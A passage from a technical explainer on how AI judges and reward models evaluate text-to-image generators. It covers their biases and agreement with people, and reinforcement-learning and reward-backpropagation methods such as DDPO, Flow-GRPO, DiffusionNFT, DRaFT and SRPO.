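| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.0% | 59.1% | 64.1% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the overall figures is about 3 points. The middle column matters most, because fine-tuning depends on this kind of comparison. In that column, Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model in the test, scores only 9 points above chance.

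Hu and colleagues also tested reward models trained on human choices. HPSv3 reached 60.2%, UnifiedReward 59.8%, PickScore 58.6% and ImageReward 54.0%. Preference training helps, since HPSv3 and UnifiedReward both build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 50.4% without it. But the strongest general models still scored higher than any of these specialised ones, perhaps because many of the reward models were trained on images from much older generators.

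These percentages are lower, and the gap between models and people is wider, than they would be on randomly chosen pairs of images. The team first ran nine AI judges over the candidate pairs and discarded those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They then dropped pairs on which the human annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. The remaining pairs are hard for models but clear to people, who agreed with each other 95.3% of the time.

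In image editing, how often a model agrees with people depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 74.9% of MMRB2's editing pairs and 87.1% of those in *GEditBench v2* (2026). The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B agreed on 61.7% and 73.1%. Each model's agreement therefore differed by 11 to 12 points between the two sets of pairs, almost as much as the 13 to 14 points between the two models.

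Even so, hard pairs don't fully explain why small judges do poorly. *AutoRubric-T2I* tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs from the PickScore and HPSv3 datasets, where it scored 62.2% and 60.4%, close to its 59.4% on MMRB2. Training may narrow the gap between small and large judges. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge trained to explain its preferences comes close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

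Other recent studies give similar figures. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), an AI reviewer agreed with people on about 70.3% of pairs, excluding those that either had called a tie. AI judges also disagree with each other. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model gave the same verdict on 70% of 300,000 pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. The human labels contain mistakes too. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, another common test, and removed doubtful samples before using it.

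Judges do much better on single yes-or-no questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 checklist questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 93.0% of the person's answers and Qwen3.5-27B with 91.9%. These rates overstate how well the judges do, because about 70% of the correct answers were "yes". When the correct answer was "no", these two judges said "yes" 15% to 19% of the time. The weaker Qwen3-VL-32B did so about half the time, so using it as a judge would reward a generator for many details it had left out.

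The questions are another source of noise. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the ranking of 11 image systems barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of average scores. On single prompts, the correlation averaged only 0.67. Much of this noise cancels out when a leaderboard averages over hundreds of prompts, but it matters far more in training, which compares images within one prompt.

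### Judge errors that matter in training

Much of the judges' error is systematic, so it does not average out during training. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgements from the same model, the GPT and Gemini judges gained only about 1 point and the Qwen3-VL judges gained nothing.

The order of the images is one cause of such repeated errors. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts. The model picked the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an unbiased judge, and reordering the images changed its choice on 54% of prompts. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes did not help. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) separated this effect from randomness in a judge's verdicts on image edits. Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when two images swapped places, but only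 10.5% when it judged the same pair again in the same order.

The usual remedy is to show the judge the images in every order and keep only the verdicts that agree. *When the Judge Acts* kept 46% of prompts this way, and on those the judge's advantage over random choice was more than twice as large. But the generator learns nothing from the discarded comparisons. They probably include many of the close calls, which matter more as the generator improves.

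Tied scores cause a similar loss of training signal. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract the average reward for a prompt from each image's reward, so if every image gets the same score, the prompt provides no signal. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images for *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. In each pair, one image was sound and the other had a structural defect. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A vision-language model fine-tuned to check prompt match tied on 149 pairs, and UnifiedReward tied on 92.

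The human preference score HPS never tied, but it ranked the defective image higher on 94 of the 202 pairs, so its choices were close to random. UnifiedReward was right on 86 of the 110 pairs it didn't tie, or 78%. Missing these defects matters because a generator can then produce fused limbs or duplicated objects without losing reward. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found the same weakness in a general judge. Its ratings matched people's best on relevance to the prompt, but they were too high for images with flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

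Asking about defects directly seems to help. Hong and colleagues automatically refined a written instruction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B until its answers separated defect-free images from defective ones. They used the probability that it found no artifacts as a score. The score ranked the defect-free image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself scored no better than chance on MMRB2, so a weak general judge can still be useful for one well-defined question.

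Judges can also inherit preferences from their training. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.29 million scored captions from 12 multimodal models. After separating preference from differences in quality, they found that judges tended to favour their own captions, and sometimes those of related models. They suggest that shared components and overlapping training data may be responsible. Because they studied captions rather than generated images, the result is a reason to test image judges for the same bias but doesn't show that they have it.

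### Using the same kind of model to train and to test

Selecting images with a judge also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose half of a generator's images match the prompt, and a judge passes all of these plus a fifth of the others. Of the images that pass, 83% match the prompt, but the same judge would score them at 100%. A second judge that errs equally often but on unrelated images would pass 87%, which is much closer to the truth. If the second judge shares the first one's mistakes, its score moves back towards 100%. Training on the judge's verdicts carries the same risk, because it makes the images that pass more common, including those that don't match the prompt.

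*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found this problem when comparing two ways to get better images. One trained the generator with reinforcement learning, and the other generated 16 images and had a vision-language model pick the best. Among images that people considered wrong, AI judges were far more likely to pass those picked by the vision-language model than those from the trained generator. The gap between the two methods was therefore smaller in the AI judges' ratings than in people's.

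The picker contained a Qwen3 language model, so the team repeated the test with Idefics3-8B, a judge from another developer, built on Llama 3.1. It was just as lenient towards the picked images. Object detection was uneven on prompts involving colour, even with a colour classifier unrelated to the training reward, so it was not a neutral alternative either. The team added these checks after the main analysis, which makes them less conclusive than a planned test, but they suggest that using a judge from another developer is not enough to make an evaluation independent.

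The Arena-T2I Hard leaderboard raises a related concern, that an AI judge may favour image models from its own company. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and Gemini 3 Flash answered them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image came first with 0.855, ahead of xAI's Grok Imagine with 0.849. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, Grok Imagine led by 0.803 to 0.802. These differences are too small to show favouritism, and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in both cases. A ranking by an unrelated judge, or by people, would be a better test.

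Ban, Xie and colleagues used people to check their fine-tuned generator. They trained it with a Qwen judge and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare it with six other versions. They then collected 1,899 human votes without showing voters the AI verdicts. People favoured the same version as Gemini in all six comparisons. This is good evidence about which generator was better, but weaker evidence about how reliable Gemini is on any single pair.

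### People choose the standard and an AI applies it

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a small art project from March 2026 that divided the work between people and AI differently. The project trained a language model to paint by writing JavaScript, so that a person could edit the picture by editing the code. For a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour", the model wrote a program, a browser turned it into an image, and an automatic reward graded the image.

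The first reward combined nine signals and levelled off at about 0.65, while the model kept producing the same flat, clip-art flower. Five of the signals, making up nearly half of the reward, came from AI judges that scored qualities such as technique and depth. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they were mostly measuring the same thing. The scores, out of ten, also clustered near zero. Another third of the reward depended on the length of the code, and every program soon earned that third in full.

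Narreddi then sorted 1,664 generated images by hand into "love", "okay" and "nope", and used 581 of them as references, including all 117 in the "love" group. In the new system, the judge compared each new painting with two references drawn at random and chose the better watercolour. The painting's win rate in these comparisons made up 60% of the reward. HPSv3 supplied another 30%, and basic checks on the code supplied the rest.

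The next run reached the old plateau three times as fast and went past it, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. The old and new rewards measure different things, so the higher number does not by itself prove that the paintings were better. The redesign also changed the references, the type of judging and the weights at once, which makes it hard to know what helped most. Still, it made the judge's task easier, because the judge compared each painting with examples that a person had already rated instead of grading it on an abstract scale.

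## How does an image model learn from a score by trial and error?

Reward models, judges and detectors all turn an image into a number, and reinforcement learning uses that number to change the generator. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and the reward scores them. Training then makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely and those that led to low-scoring images less likely. This requires only the score, without knowing how each pixel affected it. In their survey, Ma and colleagues count this among the main attractions of reinforcement learning, because many useful rewards, such as a count of detected objects, provide no gradient for training the generator.

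### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as one decision:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy image.
- The policy is the generator's probability distribution over that next image.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the finished image's score.

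Call the prompt c, the noisy image with t steps left xₜ, and the finished image x₀. The policy gradient, which is the change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest, is

gradient = average of [ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

To estimate which change in the weights would raise the average reward, the developer generates some images, works out which change would have made each step in generating them more likely, and multiplies that change by the image's reward.

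The formula is practical because each step has a simple probability. The network's prediction fixes the mean μ of the next image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a known spread σ, so

log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The probability of the finished image has no such formula. Many different paths of noisy images could end at the same picture, and calculating its exact probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. The policy gradient avoids this sum because it uses only the path the sampler took.

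Suppose an image has a single pixel, the network sets the mean of the next step at 0.2 with a spread of 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.3. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.1² = 10. Training raises the mean towards 0.3 if the finished image scores well, and lowers it if the image scores badly and the reward is negative. The random deviations from the mean serve as the trials, because a draw of exactly 0.2 would give a slope of zero and the network would learn nothing from it.

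### The first two methods

Black and colleagues named their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) and tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.4. In each round, the generator made 256 images in 50 steps apiece. The simpler version of DDPO updates the weights once per round, because the formula holds only for images from the current weights. The other version makes four updates and corrects for the change in the weights by multiplying each step's term by a ratio:

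ratio = p_new(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

This correction becomes unreliable as the new weights move away from the old ones. DDPO therefore uses clipping, a technique from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Once the ratio for a good image rises above a set limit, raising it further brings no benefit, and a matching limit applies to lowering the ratio for a bad image. Black and colleagues set these limits only 0.0001 either side of 1, a much narrower range than is usual in other reinforcement learning tasks.

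Black and colleagues chose rewards that are hard to express in a prompt. One was the size of the image as a JPEG file, which they minimised in one experiment and maximised in another. People rarely caption pictures with their file size, so asking for a small file in the prompt doesn't work. Another was LAION's aesthetic predictor. On all three tasks, DDPO reached a higher reward than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images. Lee and colleagues had used reward-weighted training earlier that year with a single batch of images. It stayed behind DDPO even when Black and colleagues repeated it over many rounds with fresh images. These comparisons measure how effectively each method raises the score, not how good the pictures are. For their example images, the team picked by eye the last checkpoint before quality began to fall.

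The third kind of reward was an early form of AI feedback. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as washing dishes. The original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce. The generator still improved on this prompt, which Black and colleagues attribute to learning from the other prompts. Zhang and Liu later gave the same explanation for spatial relations. The training also carried over to new animals and to a new activity, taking an exam.

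Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although style was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because most pretraining images of animals doing household chores are cartoons, or because simple drawings are easier for LLaVA to interpret.

Two practical details from this work reappear in later methods. The team subtracted each prompt's average reward and divided by its standard deviation, so that images from easy prompts would not always count as successes. They also had to train the guided prediction, because quality fell quickly after the first round when they trained only the prompted one. The work used modest compute by current standards, about four hours on a TPU v4-64 pod (a cluster of Google's AI chips) for 50,000 images.

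Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same formulation in *DPOK* and added a KL penalty. They could not compute the penalty on finished images directly, again because nobody can compute the images' probability. They proved that the KL divergence between the finished images is never more than the sum of the divergences at each step, and penalised that sum instead. Each term is easy to compute because, for two Gaussians with the same spread, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

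Fan and colleagues used ImageReward to train Stable Diffusion v1.5, mostly with a separate model for each prompt. They compared reinforcement learning, which used 20,000 images that the generator made as it learned, with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the original generator, weighted by reward. Eight raters compared sets of images for four prompts and preferred the reinforcement learning model for both prompt match and quality. The researchers attribute the difference to the new images, because supervised training can only imitate good examples from the original generator, while reinforcement learning scores the generator's current images, including ones that the original would rarely have produced.

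Training one model on 183 varied prompts raised its average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 but barely changed its aesthetic score (5.31 to 5.35). Both were measured on the training prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones. In one example, the original model often drew images related to whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. After training on this prompt with a human preference score, it drew flowers.

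### Making a deterministic sampler random

Flow-matching models usually have a deterministic sampler, so the deviation xₜ₋₁ − μ is always zero and provides no signal for the policy gradient. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by replacing the sampler during training with a random one that produces the same distribution of images at every noise level.

An ordinary step of length h moves the image from x to x − h · v, where v is the predicted velocity. The prediction also implies an estimate of the noise in the image, n = x + (1 − t) · v. (For a perfect prediction, substituting x = (1 − t) · image + t · noise and v = noise − image leaves exactly the noise.) The random step is

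next image = x − h · (v + σ² / (2t) · n) + σ · √h · ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Compared with the ordinary step, this removes a little more of the estimated noise and puts new noise in its place. If the two amounts balance, each image follows a more erratic path, but the images as a whole keep the same distribution. The balance is exact only for very small steps and a perfect network. In practice, Liu and colleagues could see no difference between images from the two samplers at 40 steps.

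The step now has a mean and a spread, so the policy gradient applies as it did in DDPO. Liu and colleagues set the noise level to σ = a · √(t / (1 − t)) and varied a while training on lettering. At a = 0.1, the generator explored little and improved slowly. It learned faster as a rose to 0.7, but raising a to 1.0 brought no further gain. Much larger values degraded the images so badly that every one scored zero, and training failed.

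### Judging each image against its group

A reward of 0.5 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO usually handles this with a second network that predicts the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language models, drops that network and saves its memory. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, and each image's advantage is

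advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For counting prompts, Flow-GRPO scores each image as 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. For "a photo of four cups", a group of four images might give the following results.

| Cups in the image | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
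| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 7 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Training makes every step that produced the first two images more likely and every step that produced the last two less likely. The image with three cups is wrong, but training still makes its steps more likely because its reward is above the group's average. Once most images show four cups, the same image would fall below the average, and training would make its steps less likely.

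Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the gaps between rewards, so rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give the same four advantages as the rewards in the table. This keeps training going when the generator is nearly perfect, but it also gives a judge's trivial or random distinctions the same weight as real ones. That is a serious concern with learned rewards, which are least reliable when comparing images from the same generator.

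Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 images. Its full objective multiplies each step's clipped ratio by the advantage, averages over steps and images, and subtracts a KL penalty. With the random sampler, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the trained model's velocity and the reference model's.

### Why rough images are good enough for training

Generating images takes most of the computation. At the usual 40 steps per image, a group of 24 images takes 960 denoising steps before any learning happens. Liu and colleagues cut this to 10 steps per image, or 240 per group. The images had shifted colours and blurred details, but training was more than four times as fast and reached the same reward. Cutting to five steps brought no reliable further gain and sometimes slowed training.

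Rough images work for training because the advantage depends only on how an image compares with others in its group. All 24 images are made with the same shortcut, and a detector can still count the cups in them. The shortcut also worked for PickScore, which is more surprising because that score responds to image quality. After training, the generator goes back to 40 deterministic steps, which removes the blur. It still uses the same network, so it keeps what it learned about layout.

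### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The best-known results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, the object-detector benchmark.

| GenEval skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Colours of two objects | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

In a separate run with a text-recognition reward, accuracy at rendering requested words rose from 59% to 92%. A third run raised PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. Liu and colleagues used 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs. Their GenEval training curves extend to roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on that hardware.

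A jump to 95% overstates the general improvement, because the training prompts came from GenEval's own templates and the same kind of detector produced both the reward and the test score. The team removed the test prompts from the training set, but the generator was still tested on the task it had been trained for. Their tests on less familiar material give a better idea of what it learned. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model scored 90% on prompts with 20 other kinds, up from 64%. After training with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, scores rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for positions in the picture plane and from 0.59 to 0.68 for numbers, but slipped from 0.73 to 0.72 for textures. The gains extend beyond the training templates, though they are much smaller there and concentrated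 in the skills that the reward covered.

Four automatic quality scores on unrelated prompts changed little or improved in the GenEval run with a KL penalty. The study has no human ratings of the trained models, so its claim that quality did not decline is based on those scores.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with three other update rules, keeping the group size fixed: fine-tuning on the best image in each group, weighting images by reward, and applying DPO to the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO scored highest, followed by DPO with regularly refreshed images. Reward weighting did not improve the model, which agrees with DDPO's finding two years earlier.

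### Which steps deserve the credit?

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes an "explosive growth" in work on these methods since mid-2025, with extensions to video, speech and 3D models. It also identifies credit assignment as a severe problem. Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage. If the image shows a misplaced cup with a blurred handle, however, an early step probably misplaced the cup and a late one probably blurred the handle.

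*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) addresses how much each step contributes to the update. It shows that a step's noise level directly affects the gradient. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and steps of equal length, the strength of the push on the velocity is proportional to √((1 − t) / t). This factor is 3 at t = 0.1, when the image is almost finished, and 1/3 at t = 0.9, when the layout is forming. Late details therefore get nine times the weight of early layout, purely because of the choice of noise schedule. According to Ban and colleagues' summary, TempFlow-GRPO instead adjusts the weight of each step to its noise level.

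*MixGRPO* (2025) aims to make training more efficient. It uses random steps only inside a short window and deterministic steps everywhere else, and it trains only on the steps in the window. During training, the window slides from the early steps towards the late ones. A window of four steps out of ten, for example, would cut the training passes by 60%, though the generator would still have to finish every image to get a reward. The narrower window also makes it easier to identify which steps affected the reward, because any differences between images caused by randomness during sampling must come from the steps being trained.

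*DanceGRPO* (2025), which appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO, applies one GRPO procedure to both diffusion and flow-matching models, for images and video, with several reward models. It also adjusts which steps to train on and how to set the starting noise. The paper reports gains of up to 181% over baselines, but these percentages are hard to interpret because many of the scores have an arbitrary zero point, and moving it would change the percentage even if the images stayed the same.

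### Training on finished images only

All the methods so far depend on the sampler's individual steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) give four objections to this in *DiffusionNFT*. Training has to use a simple random sampler, even though deterministic ones make better images in the same number of steps, and it has to store each image's whole path. Guidance adds a second prediction to train. Adjusting the denoising steps directly can also leave a network that no longer matches the noising process it is supposed to reverse.

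DiffusionNFT goes back to the ordinary training task of predicting the velocity. The generator makes a group of images with any sampler and keeps only the finished ones. Each reward becomes a weight between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip((reward − group average) / Z, −1, 1)

Here Z is a scaling constant, and the clip function cuts off values beyond −1 and 1. With Z = 0.375, the four images of cups get weights of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Training then adds fresh noise to each image and minimises

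loss = r · ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − u‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v

The target u is the true velocity, noise minus image. The network being trained predicts v, and the slightly older network that made the images predicts v_old. The second prediction, v⁻, is v reflected around v_old.

Suppose β = 1, v_old = 2 and u = 3. For the best image (r = 1), only the first term counts, and the loss is lowest at v = 3, so the network learns to imitate the image. For the worst image (r = 0), only the second term counts, and the loss is lowest when the mirrored prediction, 4 − v, equals 3. This moves v to 1, the same distance from v_old as for the best image but in the opposite direction. An average image (r = 0.5) leaves v at 2, and an image with r = 0.67 moves it to 2.33. The general rule for one image is v = v_old + (2r − 1) · (u − v_old) / β, so a smaller β means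 a larger move. Zheng and colleagues used β = 1 or 0.1.

In their tests, rewards collapsed almost at once without the negative term, although language models often do well when trained only on their good answers. How quickly v_old follows the trained network also matters. When the team copied the new weights into v_old after every round, training progressed fast at first and then became unstable. When they barely updated v_old, training was very slow. They therefore started with quick updates and slowed them down later.

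DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in head-to-head runs on four rewards. On GenEval, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 24% to 98% in about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. The starting score of 24% is for the model without guidance, and the same model scores 63% with guidance. More usefully, the trained model no longer needs guidance, so it makes one prediction per step instead of two, which roughly halves the computation for each image.

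Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards, one group after another. After 1,700 rounds, it scored 94% on GenEval, 91% on text and 23.80 on PickScore. These scores were about level with or above those of three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one of the three measures. The model improved on ImageReward and UnifiedReward too, which it had not trained on, though both are also designed to predict human preferences.

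Human votes also support the method indirectly, since Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train the versions of FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 that did better in human votes on Arena. Their result shows that the method works on much stronger generators than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but not how much of the gain came from the algorithm rather than their reward. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path, which lets them make an image in very few steps.

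### Autoregressive generators

Autoregressive image models need much less adaptation. They already explore because they draw each image token at random, and the probability of a whole image is easy to compute. GRPO can therefore work as it does for language models. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives the reward when the image is complete. Training multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the image's advantage.

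*Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes three examples. SimpleAR adds GRPO to supervised fine-tuning, which improves both visual quality and how well images match their prompts. T2I-R1 also trains the model to reason about what the picture should contain. It uses one reward to train the reasoning and the image tokens together, so training reinforces plans that lead to better images. ReasonGen-R1 also includes written reasoning in GRPO training, which is intended to make the results more coherent.

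Image tokens behave differently from words, however, and this causes two problems. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) credits another method, STAGE, with tackling both. The first is contradictory gradients. Two images for a prompt may share nearly identical patches of sky, and if one image scores well and the other poorly, training raises and lowers the probability of almost the same tokens at once. The second is unstable entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it falls too far, the images in a group become so alike that comparing them teaches the model little, and if it rises too far, the choice of tokens becomes close to random.

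## What happens when the score's gradient is followed directly?

Policy gradients treat the reward as a single number. But most reward models are neural networks, so developers can use the same calculus that trains them to compute how the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. In direct reward backpropagation, developers pass this information back through the generator and adjust its weights to raise the score.

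Suppose an image has a single pixel of value x = 0.3 and the reward is −(x − 0.5)². The slope at that point is 0.4, so raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by about 0.004. A policy gradient method would have to estimate this effect by generating several images and comparing their scores. This is easy for one pixel but harder for a 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 values. One backward pass through the reward model gives the slope for all of them.

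### From pixels back to weights

The chain rule splits the calculation into three factors:

∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂image · ∂image/∂x₀ · ∂x₀/∂θ

The first factor comes from the reward model. The second comes from the decoder, which turns the compressed image x₀ into pixels. The third comes from the denoising steps and causes most of the difficulty, because the same weights θ act at every step. In a flow-matching model, a step of length h takes x to x − h · v. A small change in the weights at that step shifts the result by −h · ∂v/∂θ, and every later step then multiplies the shift by

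1 − h · ∂v/∂x

For real images this factor is a matrix. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long chain of such factors can make gradients grow or shrink exponentially. Over 49 later steps, multiplying a shift by 1.1 at each step would make it 107 times as large, while multiplying it by 0.9 would leave less than 1% of it.

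The other difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs the network's internal values from every denoising step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB for a single denoising step, and so about 1 TB for 50. To reduce this, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. This cut the trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halved the memory. They also used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the internal values and recomputes the rest when needed, and this brought the memory down to 15 GB. Together, the two methods roughly doubled the computation per training step.

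### Three methods from 2023

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, backpropagates through only one step of the sampling chain. To find when the reward model's scores became informative, they had the generator predict the finished image directly from different points in a 40-step sampling run. Every prediction before step 15 scored badly, but the scores were informative after step 30. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random point in the last ten steps, takes one step with gradients, then predicts the finished image and scores it. It also continues the ordinary pretraining task on real images to limit overfitting.

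People preferred ReFL's images to those from the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts. The figure for reward-weighted training was 39.5%. Xu and colleagues tested ReFL against filtering and reweighting methods, so their results don't show whether it is faster than policy gradients.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) compared following the score's gradient with DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning instead. Their method, DRaFT, scores the finished image and backpropagates through either all 50 sampling steps or only the last K. To save memory, it uses LoRA and, for longer chains, checkpointing. DRaFT raised LAION's aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4.

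Differentiating fewer steps gave better results. The original generator scored 0.270 on HPSv2. Training on that score raised the average to 0.303 when all 50 steps were differentiated, 0.343 with ten, 0.350 with five and 0.347 with one. Clark and colleagues traced the lower scores with more steps to exploding gradients, and capping the gradients' size only partly fixed the problem. Their best version, DRaFT-LV, reached 0.354. It differentiates only the last step, but adds a little fresh noise to the finished image twice and averages over the extra attempts to remove it. This doubles the learning speed for about 10% more computation.

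Training only the last step can make more than cosmetic changes because the generator uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues found that the new weights had to act for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the picture substantially. A generator trained on a mixture of rewards almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the original generator did less than half the time.

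AlignProp, the method from Prabhudesai and colleagues, differentiates through a random number of sampling steps between 0 and 50. When it used all 50 every time, the generator collapsed within two passes through the training data and drew the same image for every prompt. The random version scored 3.30 on HPSv2, compared with 3.14 for ten steps and 2.91 for one, which contradicts DRaFT's result. Different training settings probably explain some of the disagreement. AlignProp's scores appear to use DRaFT's scale multiplied by ten. On that scale DRaFT reached 3.47 with one step, so AlignProp's one-step version may not have finished learning.

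AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes on four A100 GPUs, while DDPO took about 23 hours. This comparison is a weak test because the original generator already scored 2.74 on the training prompts. The human ratings are more informative. People preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82.4% of the time for quality and 63.6% of the time for prompt match.

### What came after

The 2023 methods either trained late steps, which mostly affect detail, or dealt with long, unstable chains. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains early steps without a long chain. The method adds recorded noise to a finished image, lets the network remove only a small part of it, and subtracts the rest exactly.

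Suppose a pixel is 0.6, the noise is 1, and the mixture is 5% image and 95% noise, which gives 0.98. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9 and has to remove all of it, the recovered pixel is (0.98 − 0.95 · 0.9) / 0.05 = 2.5, which is too far from 0.6 to be useful. If the network's estimate is used for only 0.025 of the 0.95, and the known noise for the rest, the result is (0.98 − 0.025 · 0.9 − 0.925 · 1) / 0.05 = 0.65. The reward model then receives a sensible image, and the gradient still passes through the network's prediction. Shen and colleagues call this method Direct-Align.

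The full method, semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO), also changes the reward. It scores each image twice, once with words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted style, and uses the first score minus the second as the reward. If strong colours add 0.02 to both scores, the reward doesn't change, but if natural-looking skin adds 0.03 to the first and 0.01 to the second, the reward rises by 0.02.

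The team trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the underlying reward. Five annotators then rated the images for each of 500 prompts. The human columns below show the percentage of "excellent" ratings.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 5.3 | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 24 |
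| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 5.3 |

SRPO did far better in human evaluation, although its HPSv2.1 score didn't rise. Direct-Align with the plain reward did worse than the original model, so most of the gain must come from the relative reward rather than training the early steps. The other methods had no reward for realism, so the comparison is a better test of SRPO's reward than of its optimiser.

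Wang and colleagues improved the optimiser instead. They run the sampler once without gradients, store every step, then recompute a few chosen steps with gradients, treating each step's input as fixed. The gradient becomes a sum over those steps, without the chain of multiplied factors that can explode, and memory depends only on how many steps they choose. A second variant keeps one factor so that the gradient still accounts for how earlier steps affect later ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein, they report better results than earlier direct methods on most measures of preference, quality and composition.

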